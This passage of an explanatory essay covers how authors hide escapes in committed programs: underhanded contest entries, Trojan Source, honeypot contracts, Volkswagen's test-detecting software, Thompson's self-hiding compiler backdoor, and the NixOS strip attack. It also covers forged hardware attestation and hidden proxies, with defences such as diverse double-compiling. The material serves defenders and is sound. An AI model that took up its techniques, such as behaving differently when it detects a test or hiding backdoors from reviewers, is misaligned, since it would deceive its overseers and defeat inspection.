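When the fee changes, the contract should collect what the administrator has earned at the old rate and then set the new one. Richards put both steps inside a single statement that records the change in a public log, with the old fee on the left and the new fee on the right. Most programmers would expect the left-hand step to happen first. But Solidity does not guarantee an order, and for some kinds of log entry it works from right to left. The sequence is therefore:

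1. The contract sets the new fee.
2. It collects the administrator's earnings, but at the new rate.
3. The check that should enforce the seven-day wait lets this happen, because the contract has not yet set the end of the waiting period.

The fee has no upper limit, so the administrator can set it high enough to take everything in the pool.

None of the judges found the trick before reading Richards's explanation, although Solidity's documentation describes the behaviour. They did find seven lesser weaknesses, including a missing protection against bad prices. Duncan Townsend, the judge who wrote the commentary, thought a good automated test would certainly have exposed the trick. Ordinary tests would probably miss Åkesson's flaw, but a reader who knew about the second definition of `float_t` could spot it. Ben would therefore be unwise to rely on reading or testing alone.

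### Text that misleads the eye

Robert M C Forster won the 2020 contest with a contract whose text appears on the screen in a different order from the one the compiler reads. The contract's owner can propose new code, which is supposed to take effect one month later. Christian Reitwiessner, one of the judges, found nothing suspicious in the visible text except that the contract stores the date of the change as a month and a day instead of the usual single timestamp.

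Forster placed invisible characters in a comment, a note that the compiler ignores. These characters reverse the direction of text and exist for languages that run from right to left, such as Arabic and Hebrew. In Forster's contract, the reversal continues past the end of the comment into the code, so a reader sees the day and the month in the wrong order and expects the change much later than it actually happens.

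In *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson developed this into a general attack, which they reported to software makers in 2021. If a file contains a reversing character, then the letters "abc", then a character that ends the reversal, the screen shows "cba". By nesting such characters, an attacker can display the pieces of a line in almost any order. Compilers usually reject these characters in the code itself but accept them in comments and quoted text, so the attack puts them there.

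In one example, a Python function appears to subtract 50 from an account that holds 100. The word "return", which ends a function, appears to be part of a comment, but Python reads it just after the comment. The function therefore stops before it subtracts anything, and the balance stays at 100. In another example, a check that the user is an administrator looks like working code but is inside a comment, so the program treats everyone as an administrator.

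Boucher and Anderson made the attack work in 12 languages, including Solidity. Only Solidity's compiler already had a partial defence, which rejected some of the direction characters. They also showed that look-alike letters can disguise a function. In most of the languages, a program can contain two different functions that both appear to be named `sayHello`, one with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic letter of the same shape.

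At researchers' request, the code-sharing site GitHub searched more than a billion changes from 2021 for suspicious direction characters. Of the 7,444 results, 98.8 percent were false alarms, and the rest included demonstrations and deliberately obscured code. GitHub now displays a warning, the code editor VS Code makes the characters visible, and the compiler for the language Rust rejects them. The Java team decided that code editors should solve the problem. Readers can protect themselves fairly easily if they think to scan for the characters.

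Attackers have used a related method since 2025. GlassWorm is malware that spreads through VS Code extensions and steals passwords and cryptocurrency. According to MITRE, which catalogues methods of attack, parts of it are written in characters that code editors do not display. iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions* reported that it infected seven extensions on 17 October, with more than 10,700 downloads. ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) described three more infected extensions the following month, with over 10,000 downloads. The security company Koi discovered GlassWorm because an extension behaved abnormally.

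### Contracts that trap their readers

Some early smart contracts trapped people who read code looking for mistakes. A *honeypot* contract appears to have a flaw that lets anyone take its money if they first send some of their own. A second, less obvious feature then keeps their payment in the contract.

*The Art of The Scam* (Torres, Steichen and State, 2019) identifies eight honeypot techniques. One type of honeypot offers its whole balance to anyone who sends at least that amount. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before it runs the code, so no payment can be large enough unless the contract was empty. Another type contains two variables named `owner`, one in the main contract and one in a template it builds on. A large enough payment sets the first variable to the visitor's address, but the withdrawal function checks the second.

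Torres and colleagues built a tool to search more than 2 million contracts, of which 151,935 were distinct. It flagged 460 distinct contracts, or 690 including copies. Source code was available for 323 of the 460, and a manual check confirmed that 282 of these were honeypots. They had taken money from 240 addresses and earned their creators 257 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $90,000 at the time of withdrawal. Only about 37 percent had any victims, and one had 97.

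The losses were small, though the total was probably higher because the tool recognized only the eight known techniques. *A Data Science Approach for Honeypot Detection in Ethereum* (2019) used machine learning and transaction records to find honeypots that the first tool had missed, including two new types. The victims had often read the code closely enough to notice the apparent flaw, then stopped looking. Public warnings seem to have helped. Of the 87 confirmed honeypots with comments on a popular website for viewing contracts, only 4 caught a victim after a comment appeared.

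### What sets off the hidden behaviour

Craver divided the triggers in the C contest into those that respond to the object under inspection and those that respond to the computer's surroundings. Ghislain Lemaur's entry belongs to the second group. The host country makes a user with a five-digit ID the owner of a log file, which makes a log message slightly too long. The overflow changes an exponent stored nearby in memory from 2 to just over 2. The program still prints it as 2.0, but the comparison now produces a NaN. Inspection experts told the judges that they could not rule out such tampering, because a host country might have physical control of the machines.

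Commitment programs can respond to many other triggers, and one of the simplest is a date or a length of time. It attracts little attention because many honest programs, including the deposit program, have deadlines. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found a timer in the engine software of the Fiat 500X. Once 26 minutes and 40 seconds have passed since the engine started, the software reduces how often it cleans a device that traps polluting gases. This can save fuel but increases pollution. Official emissions tests are fairly short, so the software can wait until a test is over before increasing pollution, without having to detect the test.

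Honest programs also check identity, as the deposit program does when it accepts delivery reports only from the Recorder. An underhanded author can leave such a check in plain view and hide what it allows. The honeypot with two owners hides which person can withdraw the money, and Richards's exchange hides how much the administrator can take.

A trigger that depends on a secret value is harder to discover. Jaime Iglesias, who came second in the 2020 Solidity contest, wrote a contract in which the administrator needs the owner's consent to replace the code. The contract records this consent at a particular location in its memory. A comment gives a standard formula for the location, but the number in the code points to the token balance of an address that the administrator knows. Sending tokens to that address makes the stored value nonzero, which the contract treats as the owner's consent.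 A reader could detect the mismatch by recalculating the formula, but would struggle to work out the secret address from the number alone.

In an open-source game, the trigger for an escape can be the counterparty's code. CliqueBot openly responds to the other program's text, so the presence of such a condition doesn't prove that a program hides an escape. The condition can also be narrow. Duclaux and colleagues' program cooperates with everyone except one named opponent, so anyone else who tested it would see only cooperation.

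The most elaborate published trigger responds to signs of a test. Regulators used to measure a car's emissions on rollers while it followed a standard pattern of speeds, which was public so that independent laboratories could repeat the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that used this pattern to decide whether a test was taking place. Contag and colleagues reconstructed it from copies of the software and from technical documents that circulate among car enthusiasts:

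1. When the engine starts, the software assumes that a test may be in progress if temperatures and air pressure are within broad limits.
2. In later versions, it compares the distance the car has covered with the time that has passed. Up to seven pairs of curves set the minimum and maximum distance at each moment, and several of them closely match official tests.
3. Once the car has strayed outside every pair, the software rules out a test and switches to its normal driving settings. It can also switch for other reasons, such as the number of times the engine has turned.

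The US Environmental Protection Agency's statement *Volkswagen Violations* says that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level in normal driving. The software treats doubtful cases as tests, because mistaking an ordinary journey for a test only makes the car run cleanly for longer, while mistaking a test for an ordinary journey could expose the cheating.

Contag and colleagues found potential versions of this trigger in 406 of the 926 software files they examined. Four files from 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to turn when the car is on rollers. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by then.

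The regulators tested the cars without reading their software, so the case doesn't show whether a careful reader would have noticed the test detection. The documents do suggest that a misleading name would have been an obstacle. The supplier, Bosch, labelled the part that recognizes tests the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which sounds like it concerns engine noise. A reader would have had to trace its result through the rest of the software to learn what it controlled.

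### Why deniability matters

Åkesson's flaw could easily have come from a programmer who forgot that a standard header already used the name `float_t`. Dunphy's is one missing character. If Ben found either flaw in Ada's code, she could thank him for catching a mistake, correct it and try again with a different one.

This undermines penalties for bad faith. Suppose, as before, that Ada gets 50 by defecting against a cooperator and that Ben's reviewer catches 19 decoys out of 20. A decoy earns her 3.45 on average, while honesty earns her 3. A penalty of 10 for every decoy caught would reduce the decoy's average to −6.05, and she would choose to be honest. But if Ben can prove bad faith in only one case out of 50, the expected penalty falls to 0.19 and the decoy still earns 3.26. He would need to prove it in about 5 percent of cases to deter her.

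An escape is harder to deny when its trigger is explicit in the code. It is hard to explain why an engine needs curves that follow official emissions tests, or why it should pollute more once the driver turns the wheel. A timer is easier to defend. Shortly before the accusations about the 500X, Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and a timer is arguably consistent with that statement because it measures only how long the engine has been running. Åkesson's program would be the easiest to defend, because its trigger appears nowhere in the code.

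A party can also admit what its code does but dispute what it promised. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, describes an example in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016). Volkswagen and other carmakers accepted that some of their software was or would be illegal in the United States, but maintained that European rules did not prohibit it. The ICCT found the wording of the two sets of rules nearly identical.

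Ben can avoid arguments about intent if Ada agrees in advance to compensate him for any flaw, whatever its cause. But honest authors make mistakes too, so they would bear some of the cost of deterring dishonest ones, and some might ask for a better price or decline the deal.

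## Is the program that runs the one that was shown?

Ben's second requirement is that the machine runs the program he read. A compiler translates that program into machine code, which is hard to read. Ben could compile Ada's source code himself and compare the result with the program she is running. But that only works if his compiler has no backdoor, and a backdoor in a compiler can be very hard to detect.

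### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Paul Karger and Roger Schell described such a compiler in 1974, when they evaluated the security of the Multics operating system for the US Air Force. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in a lecture on receiving the Turing Award, a major prize in computer science. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how to plant a backdoor in stages:

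1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognizes the program that checks passwords at login. When it compiles that program, it adds code that accepts a second password, which only the attacker knows. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognize its own source. When it compiles that source, it puts both changes into the new compiler.
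3. The attacker compiles the altered source once, installs the result and restores the original source. From then on, the installed compiler adds both changes to every new compiler that people build from the clean source.

The second change has to insert a complete copy of itself. It can do this as Howard's MIRROR did, by storing its own text as data.

Thompson used a harmless example to show how a compiler can contain something that its source lacks. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code is 11. The compiler's source has to state that number once. After that version is compiled, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, and the number 11 remains only in the executable (the compiled program that the machine runs).

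Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. As the compiler reads a program, the added code looks for the line that encrypts the password a user has typed, and inserts instructions to accept "codenih" as well. It recognizes the compiler's own source by a few distinctive lines. If a programmer asks to see the program's text at this stage, the added code does nothing, so the change stays hidden.

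The tampered compiler is 12,918 bytes and the clean one is 10,724, but someone who has only the tampered version has nothing to compare it with. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the tampered one. The group became suspicious because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. They eventually broke the cycle and got a clean compiler, but Thompson says they never found out what had been wrong.

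A compiler like this could recognize the deposit program and make line 6 accept delivery reports from one of Ada's accounts as well as the Recorder's. Ben could read the source of both the deposit program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a defence that Henry Spencer suggested in 1998. The defence needs a second compiler, which can be slow and basic as long as it can compile the first one's source.

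Suppose Ben suspects compiler X, which supposedly came from compiling source S with an earlier copy of itself. He also has an unrelated compiler, T.

```
Step 1    T compiles S    ->  Y
Step 2    Y compiles S    ->  Z
Step 3    Is Z identical to X, bit for bit?
```

Y will look very different from X, because T and X translate source code into instructions in different ways. But if X has no hidden backdoor, X and Y both do what S specifies. Wheeler compares this to using two compilers on a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The executables differ, but both print 4. Likewise, X and Y should produce the same output when they compile S, so Z should be identical to X. If X contains a backdoor that isn't in S, Z will lack it and the comparison will fail.

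Wheeler proved that a match shows that X corresponds to S, provided that several assumptions hold:

- T, the computers that run the test and the tool that compares the results contain nothing that interferes with the test. T may be malicious in other ways.
- T interprets the programming language in the way that S requires.
- The compiler that S describes always produces the same output from the same input.

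An attacker therefore has to tamper with both T and X to pass the test, and Ben can choose T after the attack. He can also repeat the test with other compilers.

A match means that Ben can review the compiler's source instead of its executable, which is much easier, but it doesn't show that S is harmless. If an older version produced X, step 1 uses the older version's source, and he has to review that too. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* mentions a Microsoft compiler that users found in 2016 to be quietly adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled. The test wouldn't normally detect that, because a compiler can match its source exactly and still do something its users don't expect.

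A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone has tampered with the compiler. When Wheeler tested tcc, a small C compiler, the results differed because of two accidental bugs, one of which left two unused bytes with unpredictable values. Once he had worked around the bugs, the results matched. He then tested two Lisp compilers, one of which another researcher had deliberately corrupted. Only the uncorrupted one passed, and the differences in the other's results led to code that looked for a login program.

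Wheeler's largest test used GCC, a widely used C compiler, with Intel's compiler as T. The first comparison failed because GCC's build process reused an old copy of one library, although its documentation said that it rebuilt everything. After he corrected this, the results were identical. So the method works on industrial compilers, but explaining a mismatch can take a lot of investigation.

### A tampered tool that spreads through an operating system

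Programs other than compilers can also carry this kind of attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used strip, which removes information such as function names from compiled programs and never reads source code.

Malka and colleagues targeted NixOS, a version of the Linux operating system. Building an operating system from source requires a compiler and other tools, so NixOS starts with a *bootstrap seed* of roughly twenty ready-made programs and uses them to build new versions of the same tools. Malka and colleagues assumed that an attacker could replace one program in the seed but couldn't change any source code or build instructions.

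They replaced strip. The attack then spreads as follows:

1. The system compiles a new copy of strip from clean source.
2. As a routine finishing step, it runs the old strip on the new one. The old strip adds the attacker's code to the new file.
3. The new strip takes over, and does the same to the next copy of strip and to the other programs that the system builds.

The attack adds code to the end of the file and changes the file's header so that the machine runs this code first and then jumps to the program's normal starting point. This leaves the original instructions intact. The added code checks whether it is running during a build and, if so, hides its harmful behaviour so that it doesn't disrupt tests. In the experiment, the added code only printed a message, but it could have stolen passwords.

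Malka and colleagues used the tampered seed to build a complete graphical installer for NixOS, with 1,199 packages. The system passed all its functional tests. Of the 3,791 programs that a user could start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions don't run `strip`.

This attack is harder to disrupt by accident than Thompson's, which depends on recognizing particular lines in the compiler's source. The tampered strip identifies itself by its file name, so changes to the source don't disrupt it. Other systems may not use strip in the same way, but Malka and colleagues identified a second NixOS tool, patchelf, that could spread an infection just as well. They deliberately made their version easy to spot, but a real attacker could infect only new copies of strip until one of them reached its target, perhaps years later.

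Diverse double-compiling would not detect the attack if Ben switched compilers but kept the tampered strip, because strip would add the same code to both sides of the comparison. This doesn't contradict Wheeler's proof, which assumes that the computers running the test are trustworthy, but that assumption then has to cover tools such as strip. In the GCC test, Wheeler treated the assembler, the linker and several other tools as outside the test, although he noted that the method could include them.

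*Reproducible builds* have the same weakness. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical executable. This takes some care, because compilers often record details such as the time or the user's name. If a company's published program differs from the copies other people build, somebody may have tampered with it. But if everyone starts with the same tampered seed, they all get the same infected program, and comparing copies won't reveal the tampering.

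### Building everything from source

One response is to make the seed so small that people can check it directly. According to Malka and colleagues, GNU Guix, another system for building and installing software, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes. From these it builds a series of increasingly capable tools from readable source, ending with a modern compiler. This is called *full-source bootstrapping*. It leaves very little room for a compiler backdoor or a tampered strip that exists only in compiled form.

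The method still relies on the processor and on the operating system that runs the first steps. Somebody also has to review the source of every tool in the chain. Thompson warned that an attacker could hide the same kind of backdoor in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of built-in instructions, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

Cox describes a more modest version of this approach. People can rebuild the Go compiler from a series of earlier releases, so it never has to compile itself. But the series begins with a version written in C, so the first step requires a trustworthy C compiler.

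Even trustworthy tools can build the wrong source. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in xz, a data-compression package that many Linux systems use. The attacker had hidden the harmful code in what looked like test files, and the released package contained a build script that extracted this code and added it to the program. That script was missing from the public repository, where most reviewers would look. Rebuilding xz from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor, so a rebuild has to start from the files that reviewers have read.

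The attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds left even less for reviewers to find. Their malware waited for the compiler to start and changed a source file during the build, as Malka and colleagues explain.

### Services that match smart contracts to their source

Blockchains make one part of Ben's task easier, because anyone can download the code that a smart contract runs. Ethereum stores this code as *bytecode*, a compact list of instructions that is hard to read, so several services try to match contracts to their source. An author submits the source, the compiler settings and the contract's address. The service compiles the source and, if the result matches the bytecode at that address, publishes the source and labels the contract "verified". The label means only that the code matched, although it sounds as if somebody has checked that the contract is safe.

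Even that comparison can go wrong. In *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit*, Ma, He and colleagues (2023) found 19 exploitable flaws of eight types in three leading services, Etherscan, Sourcify and Blockscout, and every service had at least four. Some flaws let an attacker attach false source to somebody else's contract. Others would let Ada publish harmless source for a backdoored contract.

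One of these flaws involved the information that bytecode often includes about how it was compiled. This information doesn't affect what the contract does, so services remove it before comparing the code to keep trivial differences from causing a mismatch. Ma and colleagues built a contract that caused Blockscout to remove part of the working program as well. They had changed one instruction in that part to one that destroys the contract, and Blockscout still reported a match.

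Another trick exploited how Sourcify stored files. An attacker could publish the true source of a backdoored contract, then submit a clean contract with a file path that pointed to the backdoored contract's folder. The clean source replaced the original, so people who looked up the backdoored contract saw harmless code.

The service teams confirmed 15 of the 19 flaws and had fixed 8, including these two, by the time the paper appeared. All three services still had a problem with *linked libraries*, which are pieces of code stored at a separate address. A contract that uses a linked library contains the library's address but not its code. The services checked the contract without checking the library, so an author could publish the source of a harmless library and use a different one. The teams felt that users should look out for this themselves.

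Ma and colleagues found 244 contracts whose published library didn't seem to match the one in use, and confirmed that at least 6 of them used a harmful library. One belonged to Saddle Finance, an exchange. Its published source showed a corrected library, but the contract used an older version that miscalculated prices. Attackers exploited the error, causing a loss of $7.2 million. The developers may have made a mistake, but the published source would still have misled users who read it.

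A match can also leave out values that an author sets when the contract starts. In Solidity, some of these values can never change afterwards, such as the account that receives a payment, and they may not appear in the source. Ma and colleagues found that some verification services copied them from the blockchain into their own compiled version before comparing the two, so the values always matched. If Ada stores the Recorder's account this way, Ben cannot learn from such a service's "verified" label whose account it is.

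### Hardware that reports what it is running

Ada might run the deposit program on an ordinary server instead of a blockchain, perhaps because it needs to handle private information. Ben can't inspect that server's memory himself, but some processors can provide evidence of what they are running. They contain a *trusted execution environment*, which keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. In *remote attestation*, the processor produces a signed report about the program inside:

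1. As the program loads, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code. Any change to the code gives a different fingerprint.
2. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key linked to that particular chip.
3. Ben uses the manufacturer's certificates to check the signature. He then builds the published source himself and checks that its fingerprint is the same.

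The third step requires a reproducible build, since even a harmless difference would change the fingerprint. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, attestation establishes which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct. Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer and whoever has physical possession of the machine, which is a problem if the machine belongs to Ada.

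In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation using a device that costs less than 50 euros to build. The device sits between the server's processor and its memory. In their attack, Battering RAM, the researchers recorded the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate program and its operating system, then replayed it while a backdoored version was starting (Keysight, 2025). The processor then reported the backdoored version as genuine.

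Battering RAM works on an older type of memory, DDR4. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on the newer DDR5, which they first disclosed in October 2025. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same location always encrypts to the same value. Each time the processor signs a report, it picks a new secret number, which determines the values it looks up in a table. Chuang and colleagues recovered this number by recording the encrypted values and matching them to the table. From the number and the signature, they could calculate the signing key and then sign a false report about any program, even one running without any protection.

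Chuang and colleagues used forged reports to defeat the protection of several real systems, including BuilderNet, which helps to assemble Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. Many blockchain services let anyone join with a machine that can produce a valid report, wherever the machine is. The manufacturers designed trusted execution environments to protect programs even from the company that operates the machine, but only if nobody tampers with the hardware. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it didn't plan any mitigations because physical attacks were outside the scope of its design. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

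Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software running on outdated firmware can extract the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. The attack works on the first generation of AMD processors to support this form of attestation.

If attestation is safe only when someone trustworthy has the machine, Ben needs to know who has it. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that organizations such as cloud providers issue a certificate for each processor they manage. The certificate contains the chip's unique identifier, which Ben compares with the one in the attestation report. A key that Ada has extracted from her own chip won't help her, because the manufacturer's certificate links it to an identifier that the provider hasn't certified. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, but it doesn't protect Ben if the provider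 gives Ada physical access to the machine.

### Checking the deposit program

If the deposit program runs on a blockchain, Ben can carry out most of the comparison himself without relying on a matching service:

1. He downloads the bytecode at the program's address, preferably from more than one source.
2. He compiles the text he has read, using the same compiler version and settings as Ada but a copy of the compiler that he obtained independently. He then compares the two versions and finds out the reason for every difference.
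3. He reads the values that Ada set when the program started, and confirms that the accounts for Ada, Ben and the Recorder belong to the right people.
4. He checks whether the program passes any of its work to code at another address, which might be a linked library or a hidden proxy that lets somebody replace the code later. If it does, he has to examine that code as well.

These steps don't protect him from a compiler with a backdoor that none of its users have noticed. A compiler without a backdoor can also make mistakes, as a fault in the compiler for Vyper, another smart contract language, has shown. A verified compiler, which comes with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly, would reduce that risk. Ben could also pay an expert to read the bytecode. Wheeler considers this impractical for an entire compiler, but it is feasible for the twelve-line deposit program,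 and it removes the need to trust any compiler.

If the program runs on a server, Ben should insist on an attestation report from a recent processor in a data centre that Ada can't enter. He then has to trust the company that runs the data centre to keep her away from the hardware. He would have to trust an escrow agent with more, since the agent judges whether the goods arrived and pays out the money, but the company is still a third party, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

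## Who can change or overrule the code after it is published?

Ben's third requirement is that nobody can change, replace or overrule the program before it has paid out. Ethereum doesn't let anyone edit a smart contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but many authors want to be able to correct their mistakes, so they build in a way around this rule.

### Replaceable code behind a fixed address

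The usual method is a *proxy*, a small contract that users call at a fixed address. As Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* explains, the proxy holds the records and relies on a second contract, the *implementation*, for its instructions. The proxy stores the implementation's address and runs the code there on its own money and records. Somebody can upgrade the program by changing the stored address. Neither contract's code changes, but users who call the proxy now get different behaviour.

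Suppose Ada puts the deposit program behind this proxy:

```
implementation = address of the deposit program
upgrade(sender, new_address):
    if sender is Ada:  implementation = new_address
any other call:
    run the code at implementation on this proxy's money and records
```

Ben reads the twelve lines of the deposit program and confirms that they match the bytecode. On day 29, Ada publishes another program and points the proxy to it. The new program refunds her whether or not anyone has recorded a delivery. On day 31, she calls `settle` and gets her 100 units back.

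Ada can use the power to upgrade to keep her deposit even if she fails to deliver, so the deposit protects Ben no better than a promise would. The proxy doesn't hide this power, and Ben is misled only if he overlooks the proxy or assumes that Ada will use it just for repairs. However, the 2020 Solidity contest showed that an upgrade function can also give more power than it appears to.

Ada can escape her commitment without replacing any code if she controls the right setting. Many contracts have an administrator, or owner, who can change some settings, and anyone with the secret key to the administrator's account can use this power. If Ada could choose a new Recorder, she could appoint herself and report a delivery that never took place.

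Stake DAO's *vsdCRV Incident Disclosure* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a token contract. The contract's owner could choose which contract on another blockchain it trusted. An attacker used the owner's authority to make it trust the attacker's contract, then used that contract to create unbacked tokens. Stake DAO's developers normally launch a contract from a temporary account, then transfer ownership to a group that must approve changes together. They never finished the transfer for this contract, so the temporary account still owned it about 27 months later. Ben should therefore check who owns a contract now, even if Ada has a sensible policy about who is supposed to own it.

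### New code at an old address

Until 2024, an author could also destroy a contract and put a different one at the same address. An attacker did this in May 2023 to take over the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of its TORN tokens can lock them up to vote on proposals. Each proposal is a contract with published source code, which the governance contract runs with its own powers if the proposal passes.

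The attacker's proposal resembled one that had already passed but had an extra function, according to OpenZeppelin (2023), a smart contract security company. The function allowed the attacker to destroy the proposal after the vote. To replace it, the attacker had to get different code to the same address, which Ethereum's rules seem to prevent. Ethereum calculates a new contract's address in one of two ways:

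- `CREATE` uses the creator's address and the number of contracts it has created so far. This number normally only goes up, so the next contract gets a different address.
- `CREATE2` uses the creator's address, a number that the creator chooses, and the new contract's code. Different code therefore leads to a different address.

Composable Security, another security company, explains how the attacker combined the two:

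1. Contract A used `CREATE2` to create contract B, and B used `CREATE` to create the proposal, C.
2. After voters approved C, the attacker destroyed both B and C.
3. A created B again. B's code was the same, so it got the same address, but its count of contracts started again from the beginning.
4. B created a contract with new code. Since B's address and count were the same as the first time, the new contract got C's address.

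The new code credited 10,000 TORN to each of several accounts that had locked up none. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes and control of the organization. Fortune (2023) reported that the attacker took more than $1 million, then proposed returning control, which voters overwhelmingly approved.

The voters could read the true source of the contract at that address, but they approved the address, and its contents changed after the vote and before the code ran. Ben would face the same danger from the day he turns away his other suppliers until the day the program pays.

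Ethereum closed this route in March 2024. EVM Threat Models explains that a contract on Ethereum's main network can now erase its code only in the transaction that creates it. Other networks may have different rules, so Ben should check whether a contract there can erase its code and how its author created it.

### A hidden proxy

In July 2025, investigators discovered proxies designed to survive this sort of check. Dedaub, a security company that helped with the investigation, named the method "Clandestine Proxy In the Middle of Proxy", or CPIMP, in *CPIMP Attack*.

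The attack takes advantage of a gap when a team launches its program. Many teams create a proxy in one transaction and initialize it in another, which sets its administrator and other starting values. In between, anyone can initialize it. An attacker who sees the team's second transaction waiting can pay a higher fee to go first. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker initializes the proxy and inserts a contract of their own between it and the real implementation.
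2. The team's transaction still succeeds, so the team has no reason to suspect anything.
3. The contract in the middle passes most calls on to the real implementation, and the program works normally.
4. At the end of every transaction, the contract in the middle writes its own address back into the proxy. A normal upgrade therefore doesn't remove it.

Etherscan, the most popular website for viewing Ethereum contracts, displayed the real implementation. Different types of proxy store the implementation's address in different places, and Etherscan checked several of them. The attacker put the hidden contract's address in the place that the proxy used and the real implementation's address in a place that an older type used, which was the one Etherscan read. The detailed record of each transaction contained a clue, since every call from the proxy passed through two contracts instead of one.

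Dedaub and others found dozens of affected contracts on several blockchains, with at least tens of millions of dollars at risk. The attacker had not taken the money, apparently to wait for larger sums. Rescuing one project could have prompted the attacker to empty the others, so the investigators spent 36 hours preparing to rescue most of them at about the same time. Some of the hidden contracts made this harder by blocking any transfer of more than 90 percent of the balance.

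They prevented most of the potential losses, but Kinto, a blockchain network, lost $1.55 million that July. The Defiant reported that Kinto shut down two months later.

The operators of USPD, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, launched their program in September, after Dedaub published its warning. Rekt's *USPD* (2025) reconstructs the timing from blockchain records. The proxy appeared at 9:01:59 on 16 September. The attacker initialized it 12 seconds later, and the team's transaction arrived 24 seconds after that. On 4 December the attacker upgraded the proxy to code that accepted the same collateral ten times over, created 98 million USPD and took about $1 million. In an alert that day, reported in *USPD stablecoin protocol exploited for $1M via proxy breach* (2025), the team gave the same account of how the attacker got in and said that the disguise fooled Etherscan. Vora, Lei and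 colleagues (2026), who work for OpenZeppelin, also attribute the Kinto and USPD thefts to this method.

Two companies had audited USPD's code, and its team said the contract's logic was not at fault. That seems correct. The auditors had reviewed the code the team meant to launch, which didn't include the attacker's contract.

The attackers in these cases were outsiders, but Ada could do the same thing to her own program. She could initialize it from an anonymous account a few seconds before her official transaction. If anyone found the hidden contract, she could claim to be a victim too, and the blockchain records would support her story.

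Ben can guard against this by insisting that Ada create and initialize any proxy in a single transaction, which leaves no gap between the two steps. Nethermind, one of USPD's auditors, recommends this and also advises reading the implementation's address directly from the proxy's storage instead of relying on a website. Ben can then follow a call through every contract it reaches. A correct result from the call isn't enough, because the hidden contracts could treat particular users or functions differently.

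### The platform can overrule every program on it

A change to the network's rules can alter how a published contract behaves, even if the contract's code stays the same. The change that ended the Tornado Cash trick affected contracts that were already running. Some contract authors had relied on being able to replace a contract at the same address. In the public discussion of *EIP-6780*, the proposal for the change, one user complained that people expected smart contracts to be immutable, yet Ethereum's developers were "arbitrarily changing" how existing ones behaved.

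The people who run a network can also overrule a single program on it. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million. The code allowed this, and nobody had an administrator key that could reverse it. Ethereum's developers released new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could claim refunds, and most of the network adopted it that July. Those who objected kept the old rules and the old ledger, which became a separate network called Ethereum Classic.

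Some networks have since built in a more convenient power, the ability to freeze specific accounts. For *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), the security lab of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used an AI model to search the code of 166 blockchains and checked the results by hand. It found that 16 could already freeze accounts and another 19 could potentially do so in future. Five of the 16 keep the list of frozen accounts in their public software, one keeps it in a smart contract, and the other ten keep it in private files on the computers of *validators*, the participants who approve transactions.

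One of those ten is Sui. Its software had contained a freezing function since April 2023, but the public learned of it only in May 2025, after a thief took about $223 million from an exchange on the network. Validators froze $162 million of this, then voted 90.9 percent in favour of moving the money out of the thief's account so that the victims could get it back.

Bybit's count covers powers that are already in the code or close to it, so it understates how many networks could intervene. Ethereum is on neither list, despite what happened to The DAO. Sonic is also missing from both, although Vora and colleagues describe how its team froze a thief's account in November 2025. The team set the account's balance of Sonic's own currency to zero so that it couldn't pay transaction fees. The thief got round this by signing a permission that let another account move the stolen tokens.

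Ada probably can't persuade the people who run a network to rescue her from losing 100 units. But they have intervened on some networks when large losses hit many people, and a big enough commitment could cause such losses by working as written. If Ada were a company with thousands of investors, she might expect to be rescued, and Ben would have to take that into account.

Programs on a blockchain also use digital signatures to establish who sent each instruction. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms.

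### Code that nobody controls

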